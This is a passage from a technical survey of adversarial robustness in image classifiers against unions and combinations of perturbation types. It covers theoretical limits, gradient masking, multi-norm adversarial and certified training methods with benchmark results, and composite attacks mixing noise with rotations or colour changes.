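If robustness to one ball did not conflict with robustness to the other, one network could match the best specialist against each attack, with 71.0% accuracy in l_infinity and 66.2% in l_1. Its union accuracy would be 66.2% if it also misclassified under the l_1 attack every image it misclassified under the l_infinity attack. The "max" network's union accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower.

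Most of the shortfall comes from lower accuracy against each attack. The "max" network scored 5.3 points below the l_infinity specialist and 3.7 below the l_1 specialist. Its union accuracy is 1.4 points below its l_1 accuracy, so it misclassified nearly all the images that failed under any attack under the l_1 attack too. These figures come from 1,000 test images, and each could be off by about three points by chance. In 2020, Maini and colleagues reached a union accuracy of 63.2% at the same radii with a different training method, which closes about two fifths of the gap.

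The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-10 than in the artificial task, where a classifier with 66% robust accuracy against one attack could have at most 34% against the other. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only against l_1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy against l_infinity attacks.

The next table gives the other combinations that Tramèr and Boneh tested, with the best union accuracy from either strategy.

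| Dataset | Attacks | Specialist networks | Union accuracy if no conflict | Union accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity; rotation-translation | 71.0%; about 83% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MNIST | l_infinity; rotation-translation | 91.4%; 94.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| MNIST | l_infinity; l_1; l_2 | 91.1%; 78.5%; 71.8% | 71.8% | 52.4% |

At least some of the robustness lost in the first row is due to the training method. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. As Tramèr and Boneh point out, a program could check for these pixels, send images that have them to the rotation-translation specialist, and all others to the l_infinity specialist. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, but the "avg" network reached only 73.0%. So a classifier with higher average accuracy was possible, but adversarial training did not produce it.

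### Gradient masking on MNIST

The three-norm MNIST network has the largest gap, nearly 20 percentage points, partly because of gradient masking. A comparison of l_2 attacks at a radius of 2 reveals the masking. The boundary attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it toward the original. It needs only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

| Training | Projected gradient descent | Boundary attack | All l_2 attacks together |
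|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| l_2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Three norms, "max" | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The l_infinity network would seem more robust in l_2 than the network trained for l_2 if projected gradient descent were the only attack used. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already noticed that gradient attacks can overstate l_2 robustness in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. At an l_2 radius of 1.5, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy under a gradient attack but only 37% under the boundary attack.

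Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer, where a few filters had learned to ignore small pixel values. One of them computes approximately

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

for a pixel x. A black background pixel has the value 0, and an l_infinity attack of radius 0.3 can raise it only to 0.3, so the output stays at 0. This blocks much of the l_infinity attack. An l_1 or l_2 attack can raise a single pixel to 0.8, which makes the output 0.67 and can change the network's answer. But while the pixel is below 0.3, the slope of the filter is zero, so projected gradient descent gets no indication of which background pixels to brighten. The loss is flat and then rises suddenly, like a step.

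Such filters work on MNIST for the same reason that the rounding described earlier does. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), rounding alone raised a normally trained network's accuracy at radius 0.3 from 0% to 74.64%.

Training against all three norms favors these filters because they provide real protection against l_infinity attacks and also lower the training loss under gradient-based l_1 and l_2 attacks by making those attacks fail. The network trained only in l_2 never learned the filters, although they would have lowered its training loss further. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that this network reached a worse solution to the training problem, yet it was far more robust against stronger attacks.

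Maini and colleagues found that threshold filters in their own MNIST networks often accompanied weakness to gradient-free attacks. They warn that this is only a correlation, since a network with more such filters sometimes did better than one with fewer. Their training method raised union accuracy from 52.4% to 65.2% in a comparison designed to match the 2019 tests, though the same network fell to 58.4% under more attacks and repeated restarts. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor training. The CIFAR-10 results show no sign of the weakness to gradient-free attacks, because the gradient-free l_1 attack was much weaker there than the gradient-based ones.

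### How far the theorems apply to real images

Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are far simpler than real data and that the theorems need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues had found some support for this on MNIST, where an ordinarily trained linear classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them.

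Even in the artificial task, the impossibility depends on the radii. Tramèr and Boneh reduce the l_infinity radius from 2η to 1.5η, raise the l_1 radius from 2 to 3, and set α to 2 and p₀ to about 0.977. They then give a classifier with at least 65% union accuracy:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

For an input with label +1, x₀ normally adds 3 to the score and the weak features add 4 on average, for a total of 7. The l_infinity attack lowers the weak features' contribution by 6, which leaves an average score of 1. The l_1 attack changes x₀'s contribution from 3 to −3, which also leaves about 1. The average score is still positive after either attack. At the original l_infinity radius of 2η, the attack would lower the average score by 8, to −1.

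Theorem 1 also requires that the two attacks turn inputs of opposite classes into the same input. On images this cannot happen if both balls preserve the true label, because one image cannot have two true labels. A classifier that always gave the true label would then have 100% union accuracy, so any conflict between the two balls would come from limits on what networks can learn.

The distances between CIFAR-10 images allow a rough check. An l_infinity change of 4/255 has an l_1 norm of at most 48.2. If an image changed this way matched an image of another class after an l_1 change of 7.84, the two originals would be at most 56.0 apart in l_1. Among 10,000 images, Risse and colleagues found none from different classes closer than 65. Two l_infinity changes or two l_1 changes cannot make images from different classes match either, so some classifier has perfect union accuracy on those images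 at the radii Tramèr and Boneh used. The "avg" and "max" networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and their losses appeared on new ones. Like the class-separation argument, the distance check does not show that any training method could find a classifier that works on new images.

On MNIST, by contrast, the usual balls around digits of different classes sometimes overlap, so some error is unavoidable. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) shows how to calculate this error for two classes. The method matches examples of one class with examples of the other that an attacker could turn into the same input. The more examples it can match, the higher the minimum error. In the artificial task of Theorem 1, it could match all of them, which gives a minimum error of 1/2.

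More recent measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that when training against one attack reduces robustness to another, the reverse is often not true. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an l_infinity-trained network and compared the effects of training against 21 attacks. Training against l_p attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties of the whole image such as its colors or orientation, but training against most semantic attacks reduced l_p robustness. The starting network may explain part of this difference, because it already had l_p robustness to lose.

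## Training and certifying a model against the whole union

Raising union accuracy requires training on attacks that cover every ball. The "max" and "avg" strategies run a separate attack for each norm on every training input, so training against three norms takes about three times as much computation as training against one. Later methods try to match that union accuracy with less computation, or to exceed it.

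### One attack that searches every ball

Multi steepest descent, by Maini and colleagues, replaces the separate attacks with a single one. It takes a classifier, a labeled image, and a radius and step size for each norm. Starting from no change, it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current change.
2. For each norm, take that norm's steepest step and project the result onto that norm's ball.
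3. Compute the loss of each candidate and keep the one with the highest loss.

In symbols, with v_p for the steepest step and P_p for the projection in norm p,

$$\delta_p=P_p\big(\delta+v_p(\delta)\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\arg\max_{\delta_p}L(\theta,x+\delta_p,y)$$

Every candidate ends with a projection, so the result always lies in at least one ball, but the change can move from one ball to another during the search. In the four-pixel example, the classifier's original score is 0.7, the radii are 0.1 for l_infinity and 0.3 for l_1, and the step sizes are 0.04 and 0.05. The attacker needs a score of zero or less.

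| Step | Score after the l_infinity step | Score after the l_1 step | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 | (0.04, 0.04, 0, −0.04) |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.31 | (0.08, 0.08, 0, −0.08) |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | (0.08, 0.08, 0, −0.13) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | (0.067, 0.067, 0, −0.167) |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | (0.05, 0.05, 0, −0.2) |

The first two steps are l_infinity steps. No change within the l_infinity ball can bring the score below 0.10, so the third is an l_1 step, which takes the change outside that ball. Each later projection onto the l_1 ball shrinks the two small entries and leaves more of the budget for the fourth pixel.

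A separate l_1 attack would also have succeeded here, so the main advantage is that this method takes less computation. All the norms use the same gradient, so each iteration needs one backward pass through the network, plus a forward pass per norm to compare the candidates. This takes about twice as much computation as training against one norm. The step sizes affect which norm's candidate is chosen. With an l_1 step of 0.1, the l_1 candidate would have been chosen from the start. Maini and colleagues adjust the step sizes to correct a network that becomes too weak against one norm.

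On CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for l_infinity, l_2 and l_1, Maini and colleagues reached a union accuracy of 47.0% with multi steepest descent in 2020, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". On MNIST, "max" beat "avg" by 42.1% to 34.9%, and multi steepest descent again beat both. Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune. In a search over training settings on MNIST, about 40% of its runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40%.

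### One norm for each batch

To reduce computation, Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021 picking one norm at random for each batch of training images and running only the attack for that norm. This takes no more computation than training against a single norm.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, dropped the l_2 attack as well. Their method, E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), runs either an l_1 or an l_infinity attack on each batch. It relies on their conjecture that robustness on these two balls roughly extends to the convex hull, so they recommend it only when the hull contains the required l_2 ball. The probability of choosing norm p is

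$$\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's error on recently attacked batches. For example, a network that fails on 92% of images under l_1 attacks and on 52% under l_infinity attacks would get an l_1 attack on 64% of its batches. As the l_1 error falls, the choice becomes more even. The averages use only attacks that the training runs anyway, so they add almost no cost.

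Croce and Hein compared the methods by fine-tuning a small CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 they had trained against l_infinity attacks only. They ran each method for three epochs, or passes through the training data. The radii were 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Fine-tuning method | Unperturbed | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
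| Random norm | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| "avg" | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| "max" | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Every method raised union accuracy from 7.7% to more than 40% and lowered l_infinity accuracy by three to five points. The last three methods are too close to rank, since repeated runs of E-AT varied by about 0.8 points. They differ much more in training time, with E-AT taking about a third as long as "max". Although E-AT leaves out l_2 attacks, its l_2 accuracy here is about the same as that of the methods that used them.

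Training from scratch gave little more robustness than fine-tuning. "Max" and multi steepest descent reached about 44%, and E-AT reached 42.4%, almost the same as after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning needs a starting network that already has some robustness. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ordinarily trained network, it had low accuracy on unperturbed images and uncompetitive robustness.

### Larger networks

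Brief fine-tuning is most useful for networks that take a lot of compute to retrain. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time, with E-AT for three epochs. Its l_1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while its l_infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest reported by 2022.

They also fine-tuned the same network against l_1 attacks alone, which gave 70.2% in l_1, far above the best l_1 result of 51.7% among the 30 defenses of Scionis and colleagues. The specialist networks reached 65.6% in l_infinity and 70.2% in l_1, so a network that suffered no conflict between norms could reach the lower of the two, 65.6%, on the union. E-AT fell 14.4 points short of that, while the shortfall for the small network trained from scratch was only 5.7 points. The larger gap could mean that the conflict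 grows as networks become more robust, but three epochs may have been too few, since longer fine-tuning improved union accuracy in their tests.

On ImageNet, one epoch of training raised a small transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, at radii of 4/255, 2 and 255. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier multi-norm result on that dataset.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

RAMP, which Jiang and Singh published in 2024, adds two techniques to worst-case training. According to *S2O*, one aligns the network's raw outputs under attacks in different norms, so that gains against one norm do less damage to robustness against another. This requires at least two attacks on the same input, so it takes more computation than choosing one norm per batch.

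The second technique borrows from ordinary training. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, a later paper from the same group, uses it in the following form. Starting from the current weights, the trainer runs one epoch of ordinary training and, separately, one epoch of robust training. For each layer this gives two updates, g_n and g_c, and the trainer compares their directions using the cosine of the angle between them:

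$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\max(\cos(g_n,g_c),0)\,g_n+(1-\beta)\,g_c$$

The layer keeps part of the ordinary update if the two updates point in broadly the same direction, and discards it if they conflict. For example, with g_n = (1, 0), g_c = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 0.5, the cosine is 0.6 and the combined update is (0.6, 0.4).

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty to RAMP that discourages correlations among the network's weights. In single-norm tests, the penalty made each epoch about 20% longer. On CIFAR-10, it raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at one set of radii and from 37.1% to 37.5% at another. These gains are small, and the paper does not report how much they vary between runs.

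*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) gives up the idea that one set of weights must handle every norm. It starts with two networks, θ₁ trained against l_1 attacks and θ₂ against l_infinity attacks, and connects them by a curve through the space of possible weights:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Each value of t gives a complete network on the curve. Training adjusts only ω, the point that bends the curve, using multi steepest descent on networks at random values of t. Networks near each end remain most robust to that end's norm, while l_2 accuracy peaks in between. The method then selects four networks from the curve, one each for unperturbed images, l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. It copies their three most sensitive layers into a single network as experts, and a small router in each of these layers selects one expert for each input.

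| Dataset and network | Multi steepest descent | Single network from a curve | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

The router gives an attacker a new target. One test used an l_infinity attack designed to steer inputs toward the l_1 expert and make that expert fail. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.58%, from 19.71% under the standard l_infinity attack. If 14.58% is the accuracy of the whole network, as the description suggests, its union accuracy cannot be higher than that, and it no longer beats the two older methods on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.18%, slightly above the older methods. *Robust CurveMoE* limits the problem by admitting only experts that are reasonably robust in every norm. Loosening this requirement raised the standard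 accuracies but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack on ImageNet-100 to 15.67%.

### Why union accuracies are hard to compare

*S2O* used an l_infinity radius of 2/255 instead of 8/255, so its 59.9% is not clearly an advance on the 51.2% that Croce and Hein reached with a much larger network. The next table shows how much the radii affect results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| l_infinity radius | l_2 radius | l_1 radius | E-AT | Best method in the same comparison | Norm with the lowest accuracy |
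|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 55.4% | 59.9% | l_1 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% | l_infinity |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 25.5% | 37.5% | l_2 |

The same method scores from 25.5% to 55.4% depending on the radii, a wider range than between methods at any one set of radii. The norm that limits union accuracy also differs in each row. In the first row, union accuracy equals l_1 accuracy for all four methods, so the other two balls have no effect on the score. In the third row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of l_2 accuracy. E-AT does especially badly there because an l_2 ball of radius 1.5 extends far beyond the hull of the other two balls, so the condition for leaving out l_2 attacks does not hold.

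The attacks differ too, and a weaker set of attacks gives the same network a higher score. Maini and colleagues combined projected gradient descent with older attacks, some of them gradient-free, and restarted them ten times. Croce and Hein used two versions of an adaptive gradient attack, and both of the 2026 papers used AutoAttack.

The ranking of methods can change between papers even when the radii are nearly identical. Maini and colleagues found multi steepest descent 12.1 points ahead of "max" on CIFAR-10, while Croce and Hein, who retrained both, found them equal at about 44%. Stronger attacks in the second comparison could explain why multi steepest descent fell from 47.0% to 43.9%, but not why "max" rose from 34.9% to 44.0%. That rise must come mostly from better training. A new method's lead over an older one may therefore depend on how well the new method's inventors tuned the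 older one.

Accuracy also depends on the dataset and the number of classes. The 39.65% on ImageNet-100 is for 100 classes and an l_1 radius of 75, and the 26.7% on ImageNet is for 1,000 classes and an l_1 radius of 255, so the difference between them is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Certificates from wide linear regions

All these figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits. A certificate for the union must cover every ball, and training for certificates in one norm usually provides none in the others. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, trained networks for l_1 and l_infinity certificates at the same time. Their method, MMR-Universal, builds on the certificate described earlier, which works only if both balls around an image fit inside one linear region of a ReLU network.

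The method therefore tries to push the borders of the region, and the decision boundaries, away from each training image. For a flat surface where w·x + a = 0, the distances from x are

$$d_1=\frac{|w\cdot x+a|}{\max_i|w_i|},\qquad d_\infty=\frac{|w\cdot x+a|}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

The four-pixel classifier has weights −2, −1, 0 and 3 and a score of 0.7, so its decision boundary is 0.7/3 = 0.233 away in l_1 and 0.7/6 = 0.117 away in l_infinity. Training adds a penalty for each nearby surface,

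$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)$$

where γ₁ and γ∞ are the target distances and λ₁ and λ∞ set the weight of each norm. With targets of 0.3 and 0.1, this boundary is far enough away in l_infinity and incurs no penalty there, but it is too close in l_1, where the term in brackets is 0.22. The penalty covers many of the nearest borders at once because each region has a great many, and moving them also enlarges the neighboring regions.

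After training, the distances to the nearest surface in l_1 and l_infinity give two certified radii, and the hull formula turns these into a certified radius for every norm in between. In their tests, Croce and Hein used more general certifiers, which can also prove robustness beyond a single region. These certifiers work better when few ReLU units can switch on or off inside the ball, and MMR-Universal reduces the number that can.

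The next table compares it with adversarial training against all three norms, the "AT" rows. The radii on CIFAR-10 were 2/255, 0.1 and 2.

| Dataset | Training | Unperturbed | Union accuracy under attack | Certified union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 99.2% | 95.1% | 0% |
| MNIST | MMR-Universal | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| German traffic signs | AT | 91.2% | 54.8% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | MMR-Universal | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
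| CIFAR-10 | AT | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

The certifiers could not prove any image safe against the whole union for the adversarially trained networks, so on CIFAR-10 the true union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 42.9%. The certified accuracy of zero therefore does not show that these networks are weak. For the MMR-Universal network, the true union accuracy lies between 35.4% and 36.2%. This narrower range came with a loss, relative to adversarial training, of nearly seven points of accuracy under attack and almost twelve on unperturbed images.

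### Certified training at larger radii

CURE, the method in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, uses interval bound propagation instead of linear regions. For each training image and each norm, it finds an adversarial point within a slightly shrunken ball, then passes a small box around that point through the network. Small boxes give much tighter output ranges than whole balls, but they leave part of each ball unchecked. The training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, and a separate certifier provides the certificates after training.

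CURE trains only for l_2 and l_infinity, because bounds for l_1 are looser and the tools for computing them are less mature. Its simplest versions use either a weighted sum of the two losses or the larger of the two. The full version also mixes in ordinary updates, as described above, and adds bound alignment. On images that the network can already certify in one norm, bound alignment penalizes differences between the safety margins under the two norms. This concentrates training on the images closest to a certificate for the whole union.

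The table gives certified accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 1.

| Training | Unperturbed | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l_2 only | 78.6% | 0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Weighted sum | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Larger loss | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Full version | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
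| l_infinity network, fine-tuned with bound alignment | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Bound alignment alone raised the "larger loss" result from 16.8% to 23.6%, and the ordinary updates added the rest of the improvement. The best version's accuracy was higher than that of l_infinity training by 25.8 percentage points on this dataset, 32.0 on MNIST and 10.6 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's abstract reports these gains as if they were accuracies. On MNIST, an epoch took 153 seconds with the full version and 89 with l_infinity training.

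The benefit depends on the radii. On CIFAR-10 with radii of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, l_infinity training alone gave a certified union accuracy of 60.3%, and the full version gave 61.2%. At these radii, every image certified in l_infinity for the l_infinity-trained network was also safe in the other two norms, so the full version had almost no room to improve the result.

### Protection against changes outside the union

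Training for several norms also gives some certified protection against changes not included in training. The certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 networks trained at the larger radii.

| Change | l_infinity only | l_2 only | Weighted sum | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 10° | 27.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Rotation by up to 2° and shearing by up to 2% | 33.2% | 0% | 41.4% | 39.6% |
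| Scaling and contrast by up to 1%, rotation by up to 1°, brightness by up to 0.001 | 23.3% | 0% | 28.2% | 24.9% |

The weighted sum averaged 34.9%, compared with 28.1% for l_infinity training, and did better than the full version in every row. The input changes are very small, however. A brightness shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on a 255-step scale. On MNIST, the average over four sets of such changes rose only from 63.4% to 64.0%.

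Against an attacker who can rewrite a two-by-two-pixel patch, both single-norm CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 0%. The full version had 10.1%, and a version that trains half of each batch on each norm had 16.0%, but the weighted sum had only 0.2%. Protection against patches therefore depends heavily on training details that have little to do with the choice of norms. Training for certified robustness to rotation, scaling and similar changes also gave weak protection against the union. Those networks reached at most 21.5% union accuracy at the smaller radii, compared with 61.2% for the full version.

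Tests with attacks give similar results. Croce and Hein ran eight attacks not used in training on CIFAR-10 networks, including patches, picture frames, simulated fog and snow, and elastic distortion. The E-AT network withstood all eight on 15.9% of images, compared with 8.6% for the best single-norm network.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

On CIFAR-10, with an l_infinity radius of 8/255 and an l_2 radius of 0.5, the best certified union accuracy above is 29.3%, while the E-AT WideResNet reached 51.2% under attack. The comparison favors the certified network, because its l_1 radius was 1 and the WideResNet's was 12.

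Better proofs alone could not close this gap, because the network with 29.3% certified accuracy labels only 40.2% of unperturbed images correctly, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed that figure. Closing the gap would require either certified training that produces more accurate networks or certifiers that work on adversarially trained networks, for which the 2019 tests produced no certificates on the union.

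## Attacks that combine perturbations from several sets

Union accuracy assumes that an attacker uses one type of perturbation on each image, but a real attacker could add noise to a photograph and then rotate it. How much combining types helps the attacker depends on how much of each is allowed. A union attacker can use the full budget of the one type it picks. The affine adversary, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, combines two types, using a fraction β of the first type's budget and 1 − β of the second's. A composite attack applies every type in sequence, each with its full budget.

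Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 4, where a positive score means the correct label. One type of perturbation can lower the score by at most 3 and another by at most 2.

| Attacker | Largest drop | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 3 | 1 |
| Affine, half of each budget | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Affine, best split | 3 | 1 |
| Composite | 3 + 2 = 5 | −1 |

If half a budget does half the damage, only the composite attack is stronger than the union attacker. The affine adversary's best split is then to use the whole budget on the stronger perturbation type, which the union attacker already does. The assumption holds for l_p balls and linear classifiers but not for rotations and shifts.

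### Two l_p balls and a linear classifier

Claim 3 of Tramèr and Boneh states that a linear classifier has the same robust error against the affine adversary as on the union, for any two l_p balls and any data. To prove it, take an input with label +1 and a classifier that outputs the sign of w·x + b. Let D be the largest drop in the score that any change in either ball can cause. An affine change has the form βδ₁ + (1 − β)δ₂, with δ₁ in the first ball and δ₂ in the second, so it lowers the score by

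$$\beta(-w\cdot\delta_1)+(1-\beta)(-w\cdot\delta_2)\ \le\ \beta D+(1-\beta)D=D$$

A weighted average of two drops is never larger than the larger drop, and the affine adversary can reach D by setting β to 0 or 1. The two attackers therefore succeed on exactly the same inputs. The same argument holds for label −1 with the signs reversed. For two l_p balls with p of at least 1, the affine set is the convex hull of the union, so this argument restates the earlier one about flat decision boundaries in terms of changes to the score.

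Tramèr and Boneh add that the proof extends to classifiers that are linear within the two balls around each input. That condition is too weak, because the proof only works if the classifier is linear on the whole hull. The ReLU network described earlier, which is right throughout the union and wrong everywhere outside it, could have a constant score on both balls. It would then be linear on each ball, but the affine adversary would still defeat it.

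### A mixture that erases the label

Tramèr and Boneh also show that a non-linear classifier can resist the union when no classifier can resist the mixtures. They use their artificial task with one strong feature and d weak ones, and set the l_infinity radius to 3/√d and the l_1 radius to 3. With 10,000 weak features, the l_infinity radius is 0.03, and each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label. The table shows what each attack does to an input with label +1.

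| Attack | Strong feature | Mean of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | usually 1 | 0.02 |
| All of the l_infinity budget | still close to 1 | −0.01 |
| All of the l_1 budget | usually −1 | about 0.02 |
| One third of l_1, two thirds of l_infinity | 0 | 0 |

After either pure attack, part of the input still indicates the right label. The classifier given earlier for these radii uses this to reach a union accuracy of at least 65%.

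The mixed attack uses one third of the l_1 budget, a change of 1, which is just enough to move the strong feature to 0 from either 1 or −1. It also uses two thirds of the l_infinity budget, a change of 0.02 per feature, which cancels the mean of every weak feature. Inputs with labels 1 and −1 then have the same distribution, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

Together with Claim 3, this means that no linear classifier can do better than guessing on the union either, since a linear classifier's error on the union equals its error against the mixtures. The successful classifier avoids this limit by using only the sign of the strong feature, x₀. If its score contained 3x₀ instead of 3 sign(x₀), an l_1 attacker could use the whole budget to move x₀ from 1 to −2, and the average score would fall from 7 to −2. With the sign, moving x₀ further once it is below zero does not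 lower the score any more.

### Noise combined with a rotation or shift

Theorem 4 proves, for the same task, that even a linear classifier can be less robust to the affine adversary than to the union when noise is combined with rotations and translations. A rotation or translation swaps the strong feature with the feature at one of N positions, and an affine adversary who devotes a fraction β of the allowed perturbation to movement can use only βN of those positions. The theorem assumes that all weights are positive, the strong feature has the largest weight, and N is greater than 2.

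The proof constructs an input that the classifier labels correctly under each attack alone but not under the mixture. Let one unit be the largest drop in the score that noise can cause, and let the input have label +1 and a score of 1.1. Noise at full strength lowers the score to 0.1. The input's values are chosen so that the most damaging swap, which exchanges the strong feature with its nearest neighbor, also lowers the score to 0.1.

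That swap involves two of the N positions, so it uses only 2/N of the budget. With N = 49, the attacker still has 47/49 of the noise, which lowers the score by another 0.96. The final score is 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

Claim 3 does not apply because its proof assumes that shrinking a ball to a fraction of its size reduces the damage to at most that fraction. Here, about 4% of the movement budget is enough to do all the damage possible through movement. The data distribution produces inputs close to this one with positive probability, so the robust error is strictly higher against combined attacks than against the union, though the theorem does not give the size of the difference.

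A combined attack would also defeat the program described earlier that sends CIFAR-10 images with black edge pixels to the rotation-translation specialist. An attacker could rotate an image just enough to produce black pixels, then use the rest of the allowed perturbation for l_infinity noise. The specialist had 0% accuracy under l_infinity attacks.

### Measured losses from union to affine

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh ran affine attacks on the networks they had trained with the "max" strategy. To combine noise with movement, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, where β is the share of the budget used for movement. They then ran an l_infinity attack with the remaining budget on each result and kept the worst case. To combine two l_p balls, they alternated between updating the two perturbations.

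| Dataset | Perturbations | Union accuracy | Accuracy against the affine adversary | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l_infinity; rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity; rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity; l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

Tramèr and Boneh explain the small loss in the last row with Claim 3 and earlier observations that neural networks are nearly linear close to the data. Croce and Hein's later fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation, since l_2 robustness followed the hull instead of the union. The radii were also small (4/255 and 7.84), and a network is more likely to be nearly linear over short distances.

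The loss was still 31 of the 1,000 test images. The network may not be linear around those images, or the separate attacks may have missed a successful change inside one of the balls.

The two larger losses may be underestimates, because a more thorough search could have lowered the affine accuracies further. Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and shift on a grid for the union, but only sampled them at random for the mixtures.

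### Every perturbation at full strength

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, developed a composite attack from six perturbation types. Five are semantic, meaning they change a property of the whole image, and the sixth is l_infinity noise.

| Perturbation | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any turn of the color wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
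| Brightness | up to 0.2 added to or subtracted from every entry |
| Contrast | every entry multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 10 degrees either way |
| l_infinity noise | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Each semantic perturbation has a single setting, such as the angle of rotation, so the attack can search for the most damaging value by running projected gradient descent on the setting instead of the pixels. The attack takes ten steps for one type, applies the result to the image, and moves on to the next type. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the settings at once, which worked less well. Against an l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, the six-type attack succeeded on 95.8% of correctly labeled images when it searched one type at a time, and on 72.0% when it searched all six together.

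The result depends on the order in which the attacker applies the perturbations. If the attacker adds 0.2 for brightness and multiplies by 1.3 for contrast, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.91 when brightness comes first and 0.85 when contrast comes first.

In tests that combined two types of perturbation against an l_infinity-trained ImageNet network, changing the contrast and then adding noise succeeded on 58.2% of correctly labeled images, while the reverse order succeeded on 48.8%. With hue instead of contrast, the success rates were 72.3% and 64.6%. The order probably matters because noise added last is fitted to the already changed image, while a later change of color or contrast can make earlier noise less effective.

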